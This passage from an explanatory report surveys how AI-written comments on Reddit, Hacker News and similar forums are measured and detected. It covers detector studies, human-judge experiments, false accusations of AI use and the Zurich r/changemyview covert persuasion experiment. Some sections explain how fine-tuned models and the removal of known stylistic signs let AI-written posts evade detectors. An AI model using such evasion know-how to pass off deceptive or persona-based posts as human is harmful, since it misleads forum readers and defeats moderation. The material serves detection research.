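Repeating their method on newer comments would probably miss many AI-written ones. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested Fast-DetectGPT on replies that four language models wrote to real Reddit posts. The detector scored 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing, for replies by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but only 0.55 to 0.66 for replies by three models released at or after the end of La Cava's period. The replies could be much shorter than 250 tokens, which made the task harder. The paper also found that real posts and comments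 from 2024–25 scored almost the same as those from 2021–22. For comments, this result is nearly uninformative because the detector barely detects those by the newer models. It scored 0.88 to 0.97 on AI-written posts from all four models, so the result for posts is some evidence against a large influx of AI-written posts before 2026. The paper does not estimate the total AI-written share.

The largest recent count comes from Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*, the company analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension came across on five platforms in spring 2026. It classed 4.4% of those on Reddit as AI-written, the lowest share of the five. It classed 98.1% of Reddit replies as human, but 11.6% of top-level posts, the ones that open a thread, as AI-written. Even at similar length,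 a top-level post was about five times as likely to be AI-written as a reply. Longer texts on Reddit were also more likely to be AI-written, with a share of 13% for those over 250 words and 3% for those of 50 to 250 words, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

The users had all installed an AI detector and agreed to share their data, so they are not typical readers. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media (*LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*) that the figures are probably a lower bound, because people who install the extension are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but they may also spend more time in technology forums, which would push the figures up. Pangram estimates that its detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. If so, false alarms account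 for very little of the 4.4%. The company left out anything under 50 words, so the figures do not cover one-line recommendations.

Technology forums seem to have more AI-written posts. The marketing agency Siege Media ran Pangram's detector on 802 Reddit posts that AI search tools had cited, collected in February and March 2026. It found that 82 were likely to be AI-written, about one in ten. Posts in subreddits about technology, marketing and similar trades had an average AI score of 0.215 out of 1, compared with 0.001 elsewhere. The rankings of individual subreddits are based on too few posts to be reliable. For example, r/TechSEO's 75% is three posts out of four. The agency also sells services for getting brands into AI answers, and it counted "possibly" AI-generated posts as highly likely ones. Because it used Pangram's detector, its figure of one in ten is not an independent check on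 Pangram's 11.6%.

Estimates for the whole web differ widely. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), by a separate research team, puts the share at about one in four for August, using a model that corrects for detector errors and the mix of pages sampled. Forum estimates rest on less data and shorter texts, so the true figure for Reddit could easily be double or half of Pangram's. Still, no forum measurement so far comes near the Hacker News user's guess of 30% for comments and posts together.

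### The em dash count on Hacker News

The blog post *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (Marginalia, 25 February 2026) describes a much simpler test. It compared about 700 of the newest Hacker News comments from all accounts with about 700 of the newest from newly registered accounts. Em dashes, arrows and similar symbols appeared in 17.47% of the new accounts' comments (about 122) and 1.83% of the comments from all accounts (about 13). If each comment is an independent case, that gap is far too large to be chance. The new accounts also mentioned AI more often, in 18.67% of comments against 11.8%.

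The comparison group looks normal, which makes the newcomers the unusual group. A Hacker News user called Symbiote had counted em dashes in all of the site's comments by year and found them in 0.9% of comments in 2022, 1.0% in 2024 and 1.4% in the part of 2025 then available. The comparison group's rate of 1.83%, which also counts other symbols, fits that series.

The share of newcomers' comments that were AI-written depends on how often human newcomers use these symbols and how often AI-written comments contain them, and nobody measured either. If human newcomers use them as rarely as everyone else, in 1.83% of comments, and every AI-written comment contains one, about 16% of the newcomers' comments would be AI-written. If only half of the AI-written comments contain one, the figure would be about 32%.

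Human newcomers may well differ from established members, though. Some come to present their own project and write a more polished comment than a regular would. Some write English as a second language and ask a chatbot to clean it up. Newcomers may also use different devices, and phones and Macs often turn two hyphens into an em dash. Marginalia counted comments rather than accounts, so a few very active accounts could have supplied many of the 122. A single bot that often used arrows would strongly affect the results in a sample of this size.

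The count doesn't include new accounts from before ChatGPT. If new accounts in 2021 used em dashes about as rarely as old ones, AI would be the most likely reason for the gap. AI is already a good guess, because a tenfold difference is hard to explain by keyboards. But the count can't show why the comments were posted. Marginalia noticed some accounts posting strings of random letters or a single number, which suggests broken automation and wouldn't help an advertiser.

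### Why the signs wear out

A sign that works in one year may fail in the next, partly because models change. Bestvater and colleagues tracked 27 words and phrases that chatbots favour, such as "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal". On pages published after ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 28.2 in the second-to-last half-yearly average, then fell to 26.0 in the latest. The tidy contrast also fell, from 2.7 to 2.4, while em dashes kept rising, from 8.6 to 11.2. One small dip is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if developers were training newer models out of their best-known habits while the share of AI-written pages kept growing.

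Promoters can also read the lists of signs and remove those signs from their comments, while an honest user who asks a chatbot to fix a paragraph has no reason to do so. A forum that relies on well-known signs will therefore gradually catch more honest users and fewer promoters.

Honest users who have a chatbot edit their comments may show many of these signs, because chatbots edit heavily. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays that people revised themselves with the same essays after a language model made general edits. On a scale of how far the mix of words moved from the first draft, where 0 means no change, people's own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while the models' edits averaged 0.476. The models also added nouns and adjectives and cut pronouns. A comment that began as "I had this kettle, it broke, they sent me a new one" could come back sounding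 like a brochure, even though the experience was real.

People may also be picking up chatbots' phrasing without using one, a possibility Altman raised in the post about Codex. In *Content for Content's Sake*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) reports that replies from people known to be real now read like chatbot output, and mentions using the word "substrate" in a talk before noticing how often chatbots use it. Ronacher also found that words a coding assistant overused were rising in Google search trends, but calls the method "not entirely scientific".

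Larger studies show that the vocabulary is spreading but not who is spreading it. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) covers the full text of 2.5 million papers and identifies slightly over a thousand words whose use shifted after chatbots arrived, with plain words such as "good" and "happen" in decline. The change was strongest in computer science and almost absent in mathematics. A thousand common words can affect a good deal of prose, although the researchers call that number negligible beside the tens of millions of different words in the papers, most of which are rare. More importantly, word counts can't show whether a paper containing "delve" was written by someone who had absorbed the word or polished by a chatbot. Human imitation of chatbots is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal so far.

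Some people write like chatbots because chatbots learned the style from writers like them. The 99% Invisible podcast episode *The Em Dash* is about Bryan Vance, a journalist in Portland who writes a newsletter about grocery deals without AI. A Reddit user accused Vance of using ChatGPT because of em dashes, which supposedly "are not possible to replicate on a normal keyboard". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) gets similar accusations because a line of code, at least eleven years old, turns spaced hyphens on Willison's blog into em dashes.

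Automated detectors can make the same kind of mistake. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that OpenAI's old detector, tested on 59,947 Reddit posts, flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. The gap is small, and some of the posts may have been AI-written, as the researchers note.

### From a phrase to an account

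An odd phrase is a reason to read the account's earlier posts. Miranda (2026), in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already Use It*, recommends comparing a text with the author's earlier writing, which would have cleared Willison at once. Miranda also checks whether the author commits to a claim and engages seriously with a counter-argument.

Comparing a comment with its author's earlier writing works best for people with long histories, but suspicion falls mostly on new accounts, which have little or nothing to compare. It can also mislead. If an account wrote about gardening in lower case for six years and now writes balanced paragraphs about accounting software, its owner may have sold it, or may equally have changed jobs and started using ChatGPT. The change in style is worth following up, but only other evidence, such as who logs in or what else the account recommends,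 can show which happened.

Advice for spotting AI text can mislead readers who are looking for hidden advertising. Siege Media suggests trusting posts with specific numbers, named situations or personal outcomes, since generic answers probably come from AI. But a paid writer can invent all of these, just as Bell Canada's employees made up the experiences in their reviews. The Honeydew Labs account drew suspicion by repeatedly praising one spray, and that pattern would have been just as suspicious if a person had written every comment, with clumsy wording and spelling mistakes.

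## How well people recognise AI-written comments

Nearly all the research on how well people recognise AI-written comments uses laboratory tests, in which readers know that a machine may have written a text and guess whether it did. In an ordinary thread nobody raises the question, so readers have to become suspicious on their own. They may also try to decide whether an account is a shill, which is a different task.

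### Experienced and inexperienced judges

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that some people do very well in such tests. They paid freelancers to judge whether people or AI wrote 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, split into five batches of 60. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Reader's Digest*. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, all from 2024, wrote the other half to match the titles and subtitles of the published articles. In two batches, the AI-written articles were also rewritten to disguise them. The freelancers never learned which of their answers were right.

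Four participants did not use chatbots, or used them only for tasks other than writing. In the first batch, they flagged 57% of the AI-written articles and about 52% of the human-written ones, little better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five others, who regularly used chatbots for writing, flagged 93% of the AI-written articles and 3% of the human-written ones. Over all five batches, the majority vote of these five was wrong about only one article.

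After one early recruit did almost perfectly, Russell and colleagues looked for four more people with a similar background, so the five were not a random sample. All four also did well, and the later batches contained new articles, so luck can't explain the result. But five people are too few to show how common the ability is among heavy users of chatbots.

Individual experts were also less reliable than the group. Averaged over the five batches, a single expert caught 87% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. One expert wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. Another caught at least 87% of the AI-written articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of the disguised o1-pro articles. This expert had relied too much on signs of informality, which would be a poor guide on a forum, where almost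 everyone writes informally.

The experts looked for words that chatbots overuse, formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic conclusions and a lack of originality. The inexperienced readers attributed any unusual word or neutral tone to AI, and wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than a model. Several of the experts' signs can only be found in longer texts, since a two-sentence comment has no document structure or conclusion. Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts.

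### Short posts

Results for shorter texts are worse, although the judges were mostly ordinary readers. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) took six real posts from before 2020 and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from 2026, and the much smaller Gemma 3 rewrite them in several ways. Each of 214 regular LinkedIn users saw one original and three rewritten posts, rated how trustworthy and transparent each seemed, and only afterwards judged whether a person had written it without AI. They were right 49% of the time.

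That score is not quite the same as guessing. AI had rewritten three of every four posts, so answering "AI" every time would have been right 75% of the time. The participants scored lower partly because they assumed a human author when unsure. The test was also harder than Russell's, because the models reworked a person's post and kept most of its ideas. Honest users produce this kind of text when they have a chatbot polish a comment, and failing to notice it does little harm.

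Readers rated the posts before anyone mentioned AI, so this stage resembled ordinary reading. On average, rewriting did not measurably change how much readers trusted a post. The type of rewriting that raised ratings most also added an idea that the original writer had never expressed. Readers could not check the invented material, yet they rated those posts as more trustworthy and transparent. This is worrying for a forum where planted posts rely on invented experience.

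Studies of other kinds of text have found similar results. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish the work of six language models from human writing. Joos and colleagues cite six earlier experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, in which more than 4,600 people failed to recognise AI-written self-descriptions for professional, hospitality and dating sites. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, attributes such failures to faulty rules of thumb, such as treating personal pronouns as a sign of a human author. A reader who follows that rule will trust the typical planted post, which is a first-person story about a problem at work. In the test by Dawkins and colleagues, people judged social media posts correctly 54% of the time.

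AI-written text may be harder to recognise when its content is true. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified the source of AI-written text 58.6% of the time when its content was fake and 44.6% of the time when it was truthful. They may have noticed that the fake content was wrong and concluded that a machine wrote it. An accurate comment about a product would not give readers that clue.

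In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) had GPT-4 write replies in place of real members of two political subreddits from 2016. After reading samples, they had the impression that the real and artificial comments were hard, if not impossible, to tell apart, but they ran no blind test. A numerical comparison of the comments' meaning did separate the two groups. GPT-4 also rarely disagreed with the subreddit's preferred candidate, even when the member it was imitating had, so a forum full of such comments might look suspiciously harmonious even if each one seemed human.

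### The r/changemyview experiment

The covert experiment on r/changemyview is the only well-documented case that shows what happens when readers are not warned. The forum's 3.8 million members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich answered posts there with comments written by language models. Some accounts were presented as belonging to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the members on 26 April in a post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

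The published numbers differ because they measure different things. The researchers' anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), predates the end of the experiment. Administrata's repost of 404 Media's first report, *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, gives the totals that the researchers later stated on Reddit. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the archive of comments that the moderators released.

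| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 34 accounts | All accounts the researchers created | Administrata |
| 21 accounts | Accounts that Reddit's spam filters eventually hid | Administrata |
| 13 accounts | Accounts still active at disclosure | CMV Mod Team |
| 1,783 comments | The researchers' own total | Administrata |
| 1,532 comments by 33 accounts | The released archive, covering 1,515 threads | Jaidka and Ahmed |
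| 1,061 posts | Posts answered by the time of the draft | *Can AI Change Your View?* |
| 478 posts | Posts left for analysis after the researchers dropped deleted ones | *Can AI Change Your View?* |

According to the draft, members "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, but this does not establish that the comments passed as human. Members may have had private suspicions, and nobody surveyed them. Rule 3 normally seems to discourage such accusations in public, since the moderators had to explain, when they disclosed the experiment, that it would not stop members from discussing the fake accounts. Some comments may also have reached few readers, because Reddit had "shadowbanned" 21 of the accounts, hiding their posts from others without telling the account holder.

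Still, the case shows that length alone does not make readers notice AI-written comments. Half of the archived comments had more than 226 words, while Wang and colleagues measured an average of 34 in r/politics. In the archive, 43% of the comments made a first-person claim to an identity, such as a profession or an experience. A researcher reviewed every comment before posting it, so the result is weak evidence of how readers react to bots that run unattended.

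Reddit's filters caught 21 of 34 accounts (62%), more than its members identified in public. A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, while Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known about the project. Both statements can be true, because a filter can hide an account that behaves like a spammer without anyone finding out who runs it. Neither statement explains what the filters reacted to. It is also unknown how many genuine accounts the filters hid, so the true positive rate is 62% but the false positive rate is unknown.

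The researchers reported that their comments won deltas three to six times as often as human comments, which won them about 3% of the time. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, object that the study had no controls for bots, trolls, deleted posts or the forum's reward system, and that some of the people it persuaded may have been bots themselves. Deletions alone removed more than half of the posts from the analysis. The 137 deltas the researchers reported come to about 8% of all 1,783 comments, compared with 9 to 18% in the draft. However, the 1,783 comments may include follow-up replies that the draft did not count.

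To test whether members recognise AI-written comments, the researchers could also have posted human-written comments from similar new accounts and compared how often members accused each group of being AI. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether members missed signs of AI or rarely accuse anyone.

The dispute over ethics began with the forum's rules, which ban undisclosed AI content. The researchers admitted breaking the ban but argued that the topic was important and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on members who had not consented. That method can measure how convincing an argument is, but not whether people in a live thread notice that AI wrote it.

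Even if secrecy was necessary, the researchers neglected other safeguards. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators complained that the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. To personalise the arguments, a model guessed each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The model's instructions falsely stated that these users had given informed consent. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), accepts that some research can proceed without prior consent, but would have required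 the moderators' permission and a chance for participants to withdraw their data afterwards.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. Within days of the moderators' announcement, the researchers decided not to publish. They also apologised and stopped using the data. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced legal demands. The ethics committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

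### When human judgement helps

Experience with AI writing helps people recognise AI-written articles of several hundred words. Length made little difference without that experience, since Russell's inexperienced readers were guessing even on articles. None of these studies tested experienced readers on short comments. They would probably do better than the public, but short comments contain fewer of the signs they rely on, so the 93% may not carry over.

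Combining several people's judgements helps if each person is already better than chance and they make different mistakes. A vote among five people who are guessing is no more accurate than a single guess. Russell's experts met both conditions, since their vote was right about 299 articles even though one of them failed badly on two batches. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per judgement, so a panel of five cost $10 per article, which is far too much to pay to check every comment on a forum.

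Groups can also share evidence that one member has found. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) covers a year of activity in r/RealOrAI, where members judge whether pictures and videos are real. The community was right about 72% of the posts whose submitters knew the answer. Only 4% of the comments that gave reasons traced a picture to its source, but the community's summaries used such evidence about four times as often. A forum could benefit in the same way if one member checked a suspicious account's history and posted the findings, but nobody has measured how much this would help with text.

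The Zurich accounts show why an account's history might help people recognise AI-written comments. The released archive contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so people reading a thread almost never saw two comments from the experiment together. Anyone who opened one of the profiles could have seen about 46 on average, most of them long arguments against strangers' opinions. That would have made it easier to judge whether one person could plausibly hold all those views and have had all those experiences. But a profile can mislead, since some sellers offer accounts with an established history.

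None of these studies measured how well people identify shills. To do so, researchers would need to know which accounts had taken money, and promoters rarely disclose that.

Loth and colleagues also report that judges tire, with accuracy falling after about 30 texts in a row. This is plausible but thinly supported, because participants averaged barely two judgements each, so at most about 40 people can have judged 30 in a row. Fatigue could matter for moderators, who may read hundreds of comments in an evening.

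### Genuine users accused of being bots

Readers can also mistake a person for a bot. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 comments on a forum are AI-written, roughly what Pangram's count of Reddit replies suggests, and that people judge comments as well as Russell's participants judged articles. A single expert would catch about 17 of the 20 and wrongly accuse about 55 genuine users. An inexperienced reader would catch 11 and wrongly accuse about 510. The panel of five made no false accusations in 150 human articles, but its true false-accusation rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, it would wrongly accuse about 20 genuine users, as many as there are AI-written comments.

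Members of r/RealOrAI mistook real pictures for AI more often than the reverse, and Elmas found that this bias grew stronger over the year. Part of the bias may come from the choice of pictures, because members pick them to challenge one another and an odd-looking real photograph makes a good puzzle. Joos's participants instead tended to assume a human author. People who join a forum for spotting fakes evidently judge differently from people reading a professional network, so neither bias can be generalised to all forum readers.

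False accusations probably affect some writers more than others. Inexperienced judges took a neutral tone and unusual vocabulary as signs of AI, and people who learned formal English at school or write reports for a living may use both. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites an autistic professor who was wrongly accused of using AI to write emails, and an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" style had led her professor to accuse her. Both believed that their autism played a part. These are individual accounts, and nobody has tested whether human readers accuse autistic people more often than others.

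Liang and colleagues found that AI-text detectors flag writing by non-native speakers more often than writing by native speakers. Turnitin, which sells such a detector to schools, replied that for its product the difference was significant only in texts of under 300 words. Most forum comments are shorter than that. It is unknown whether human judges share this bias, and Russell's experiment couldn't test for it because all its human-written articles came from professional publications. The experts' 3% false positive rate could be much higher for forum members writing in a second language.

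In a 2023 survey, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and Black teenagers said so twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. These were self-reports, so some of the accusations may have been true. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026, *Frontier models need only one text*). The author was later cleared of misconduct.

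An accusation of AI writing is hard to refute because it rests only on an impression, whereas an accusation of plagiarism can be checked against the copied source. The harm to the accused person's reputation is uncertain. In a 2019 experiment that Joos and colleagues describe, readers trusted Airbnb hosts less when a label said the hosts had used an AI writing assistant, although people had written every profile. A larger experiment in 2024 found that AI labels had no significant effect on credibility, but it tested labels on information, and readers may care less about who is speaking there than when they choose a host or ask a stranger for advice.

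## How well text detectors work on forum posts

Having a panel of experts check a whole forum is too expensive, so moderators and researchers use text detectors. A detector scores a comment's wording and flags the comment if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI-written comments but also flags more genuine ones, so a true positive rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

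### Measuring how predictable a comment is

Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. For each word, the model gives a probability based on the words before it, and the detector adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total, called the log-probability, is negative and lies closer to zero for more predictable text. On its own, the log-probability is a poor guide to whether a text is AI-generated, because a complaint about a late parcel is more predictable than a comment about enzyme chemistry, whoever wrote them.

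Fast-DetectGPT, the detector that La Cava and colleagues ran on Reddit, therefore compares the text with alternatives. At each position, the language model proposes other words that could have stood there, and the detector calculates:

score = (log-probability of the text − mean log-probability of the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation of the alternatives' log-probabilities

If a comment has a log-probability of −60 and the alternatives average −72 with a standard deviation of 4, its score is (−60 + 72) ÷ 4 = 3. According to *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, AI-written texts typically score around 3 and human texts close to 0. AI texts score higher because chatbots tend to pick words that a language model rates as likely, while people's words are about as probable as a random draw from the model.

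Binoculars uses two closely related language models. It measures the text's perplexity, which is how unpredictable the words are to one model, and divides it by the perplexity expected if the other model had chosen the words. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) explains that the division helps because an unusual request can make a chatbot write unusual text. For example, the words of a kettle review in the voice of a pirate would be hard to predict, but so would the second model's choices, so the ratio should stay low.

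### Learning from labelled examples

Developers train a classifier on many texts they know to be human or AI-written, adjusting it until its labels mostly match the true ones. OpenAI's 2019 detector, which Wang and colleagues used on r/politics, works this way. So do the commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai, according to the research group Epoch AI. Pangram credits its low false positive rate to repeated "hard-negative mining", or retraining on the human texts that a classifier most easily mistakes for AI. A third commercial detector, GPTZero, relies on how surprising the words are and how much that varies through the text.

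A classifier learns whatever separates its human-written and AI-written training examples, which may have little to do with who wrote them. Zhou and Zhan (2026) found a clear case of this in *CrisisFake*. They took 3,000 social media posts about disasters and had a language model write a new post from the facts in each one. They also made a proofread version of each human post and an emotional version of each AI-written one, for a total of 12,000 texts. OSM-Det, a classifier already trained on social media, scored 0.52 on these texts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After Zhou and Zhan retrained its final layer on posts about other disasters, it scored 0.82.

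The retrained classifier improved largely by learning quirks of how the researchers had put their collection together. A much simpler program, which looked only at seven surface features such as hashtags, em dashes and length, scored 0.78 at separating the original human posts from the plain AI-written ones. When the researchers removed the hashtags, dashes and similar marks, the retrained classifier's score on that comparison fell from 0.73 to 0.59. A detector with an excellent test result may therefore fail on a forum whose members punctuate differently.

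### Short comments

The Fast-DetectGPT formula shows why length matters so much. If each word of an AI-written text is slightly more predictable than its alternatives, the numerator grows in proportion to the number of words, but the standard deviation it is divided by grows only with the square root of that number. A style that scores 3 over 200 tokens (about 150 words) would therefore score 1.5 over 50 tokens and 0.7 over 10, which is hard to tell from the human average of 0.

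Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to false positives. Scores of human texts vary more when the texts are short, so more of them cross a threshold that someone chose for long texts. If the average human score stays the same at every length, then:

false positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here n₀ is the text length used to set the threshold, z is the threshold's distance from the average human score in standard deviations at that length, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. A 1% false positive rate at 200 tokens means z is about 2.33. At 50 tokens the square root is one half, so the threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and the false positive rate rises to about 12%.

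They then tested real detectors on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, using AI-written texts from two small open models. The table gives their results for Binoculars and for plain log-likelihood, which measures predictability without any comparison. They aimed for a false positive rate of 5%.

| Length in tokens (approximate words) | Binoculars: human texts wrongly flagged, threshold from 200-token texts | Binoculars: AI-written texts caught, threshold for this length | Log-likelihood: AI-written texts caught, threshold for this length |
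|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (8) | 29.4% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 (15) | 24.0% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| 50 (38) | 16.7% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 (76) | 19.1% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 (152) | 6.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

The average r/politics comment is 34 words long, slightly shorter than the texts in the 50-token row. Setting a separate threshold for each length brings the false positive rate back to about 5%, but Binoculars then misses nearly four in five AI-written texts at 50 tokens. Janga and Zhan estimate that plain log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to detect 80% of AI-written texts, far more than most comments contain.

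They suggest that a detector should return "insufficient evidence" for texts of any length at which it catches too few AI-written ones. When they required it to catch at least 80% of AI-written texts, no detector passed at any length. When they required 50%, only Binoculars passed, and only at 200 tokens. They also found that one threshold could produce very different false positive rates for different kinds of writing. At 50 tokens, log-likelihood wrongly flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages but 0.8% of the news passages. A forum would therefore have to set its threshold using its own members' writing.

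Their results cover freely available statistical detectors and not the commercial classifiers, which do better on short texts.

### Models that imitate social media users

A promoter may also use a model that writes less like a chatbot, such as one that has been fine-tuned, or trained further on chosen examples, to imitate a style. Dawkins and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects detection. They began with 11,000 tweets that people had written before March 2022, 1,000 on each of 11 divisive topics such as abortion, Brexit and COVID-19. They then generated 505,159 posts with four language models and fine-tuned versions of them.

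The test collections were half human and half AI-written, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The ideal case used a classifier trained on posts from the same model it had to detect. The realistic case used off-the-shelf detectors, without knowledge of which model wrote the posts. The table compares each ordinary model with its more heavily fine-tuned version.

| Model that wrote the posts | Classifier trained on that model's own posts | GPTZero as sold | Binoculars with its standard threshold |
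|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 99.9% | 94.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 71.6% | 49.4% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary | 99.7% | 97.1% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 74.1% | 49.9% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 99.2% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.3% | 49.9% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | 99.0% | 82.2% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 83.8% | 49.8% | 51.7% |

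GPTZero did well on posts by the ordinary models but did no better than guessing on posts by the fine-tuned ones. Binoculars had the best result of any finished detector on any fine-tuned model, at 61%.

These accuracy figures overstate how useful the detectors would be on a forum, which can't accept many false positives. At a false positive rate of 1%, no ready-made detector caught more than 5% of the fine-tuned models' posts. Even the classifier in the ideal case, which caught nearly all posts by the ordinary models, caught as few as 12.9% after fine-tuning.

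A detector trained on a similar model's posts can be much less accurate than one trained on posts from the promoter's own model. Classifiers that Dawkins and colleagues trained on an ordinary Llama model's posts were only 50 to 56% accurate on posts from its fine-tuned versions. Training on a closely related fine-tuned model worked better. For one fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 86.4% when the classifier was trained on that version's own posts and 78.2% when it was trained on a sister version's. But a promoter has no reason to publish either version, so a defender may not have them to train a classifier with.

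The researchers also compared the wording of the posts, using the same kind of effect size that La Cava and colleagues used for comment scores. A value of 1 would mean that every AI-written post has more of the feature than every human one. Ordinary GPT-4o's posts had an effect size of 0.92 for emojis and 0.60 for length, and the fine-tuned version's had 0.05 and 0.08. The effect size for contractions such as "don't" fell from 0.39 to −0.02, although the original gap may partly come from people leaving out apostrophes, because the software missed contractions written that way. Ordinary GPT-4o used more hashtags than people do, and the fine-tuned version used fewer.

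One ordinary Llama model kept opening its complaints with "Can't believe". About 3.5% of the human tweets contained swearing, and the fine-tuned models swore about as often, but the ordinary models almost never did. A reader who looks at emojis and swearing can therefore recognise an ordinary chatbot but not a fine-tuned one. The 250 human judges did slightly better on ordinary GPT-4o's posts (61.2%) than on the fine-tuned version's (54%).

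These results all come from short political posts written by models from 2024. Dawkins and colleagues expect detectors to do better on sites with longer posts, such as Reddit, and GPTZero has changed since then. In 2026, Zhou and Zhan found a similar result for disaster posts, which were also written by a fine-tuned model. They paired Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and direct questions to a language model with several families of open models. The 14 combinations scored between 0.40 and 0.52, and most rated the AI-written posts as more human than the real ones. With thresholds set for about 5% false positives, the best combination caught 3.6% of the AI-written posts and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the human ones.

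Very short posts also limit detection, because a human and a model sometimes write exactly the same text, and no text detector can tell the two apart. In 7% of Zhou and Zhan's cases, the post that the model wrote from the facts matched the proofread human post word for word. There are few ways to report an earthquake's strength and death toll in a short post. Human and AI comments such as "I've had mine for two years, no complaints" must sometimes match too.

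Neither study shows how many promoters fine-tune a model. If most use an ordinary chatbot, detectors will catch far more of their posts than these figures suggest, at least the longer ones.

### Commercial detectors

The most useful independent test for forums is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025). They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including news articles, novels, blogs and reviews. Four chatbots from 2025 or shortly before, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote a matching text for each. About 8% of the passages had fewer than 50 words, and the reviews among these are the study's closest match to a product recommendation on Reddit. Each range in the table runs from the chatbot that was easiest to detect to the one that was hardest.

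| Kind of text | Pangram: human texts wrongly flagged | Pangram: AI-written texts missed | GPTZero: human texts wrongly flagged | GPTZero: AI-written texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts, about 970 words | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0–3.2% |
| News, about 460 words | 0.1% | 0–0.3% | 1.0% | 0–1.7% |
| Amazon reviews, about 80 words | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 2.4% | 0.5–5.0% |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words | 1.9% | 0–1.5% | 3.0% | 1.5–13.4% |
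| Restaurant reviews under 50 words | 2.5% | 0–6.7% | 3.3% | 6.7–20.0% |

In Janga and Zhan's test, Pangram and Binoculars both did worse on shorter texts, but Pangram's performance dropped far less. An older open classifier in the same study wrongly flagged 29 to 49% of human texts under 50 words as AI-generated, so the choice of detector matters a lot.

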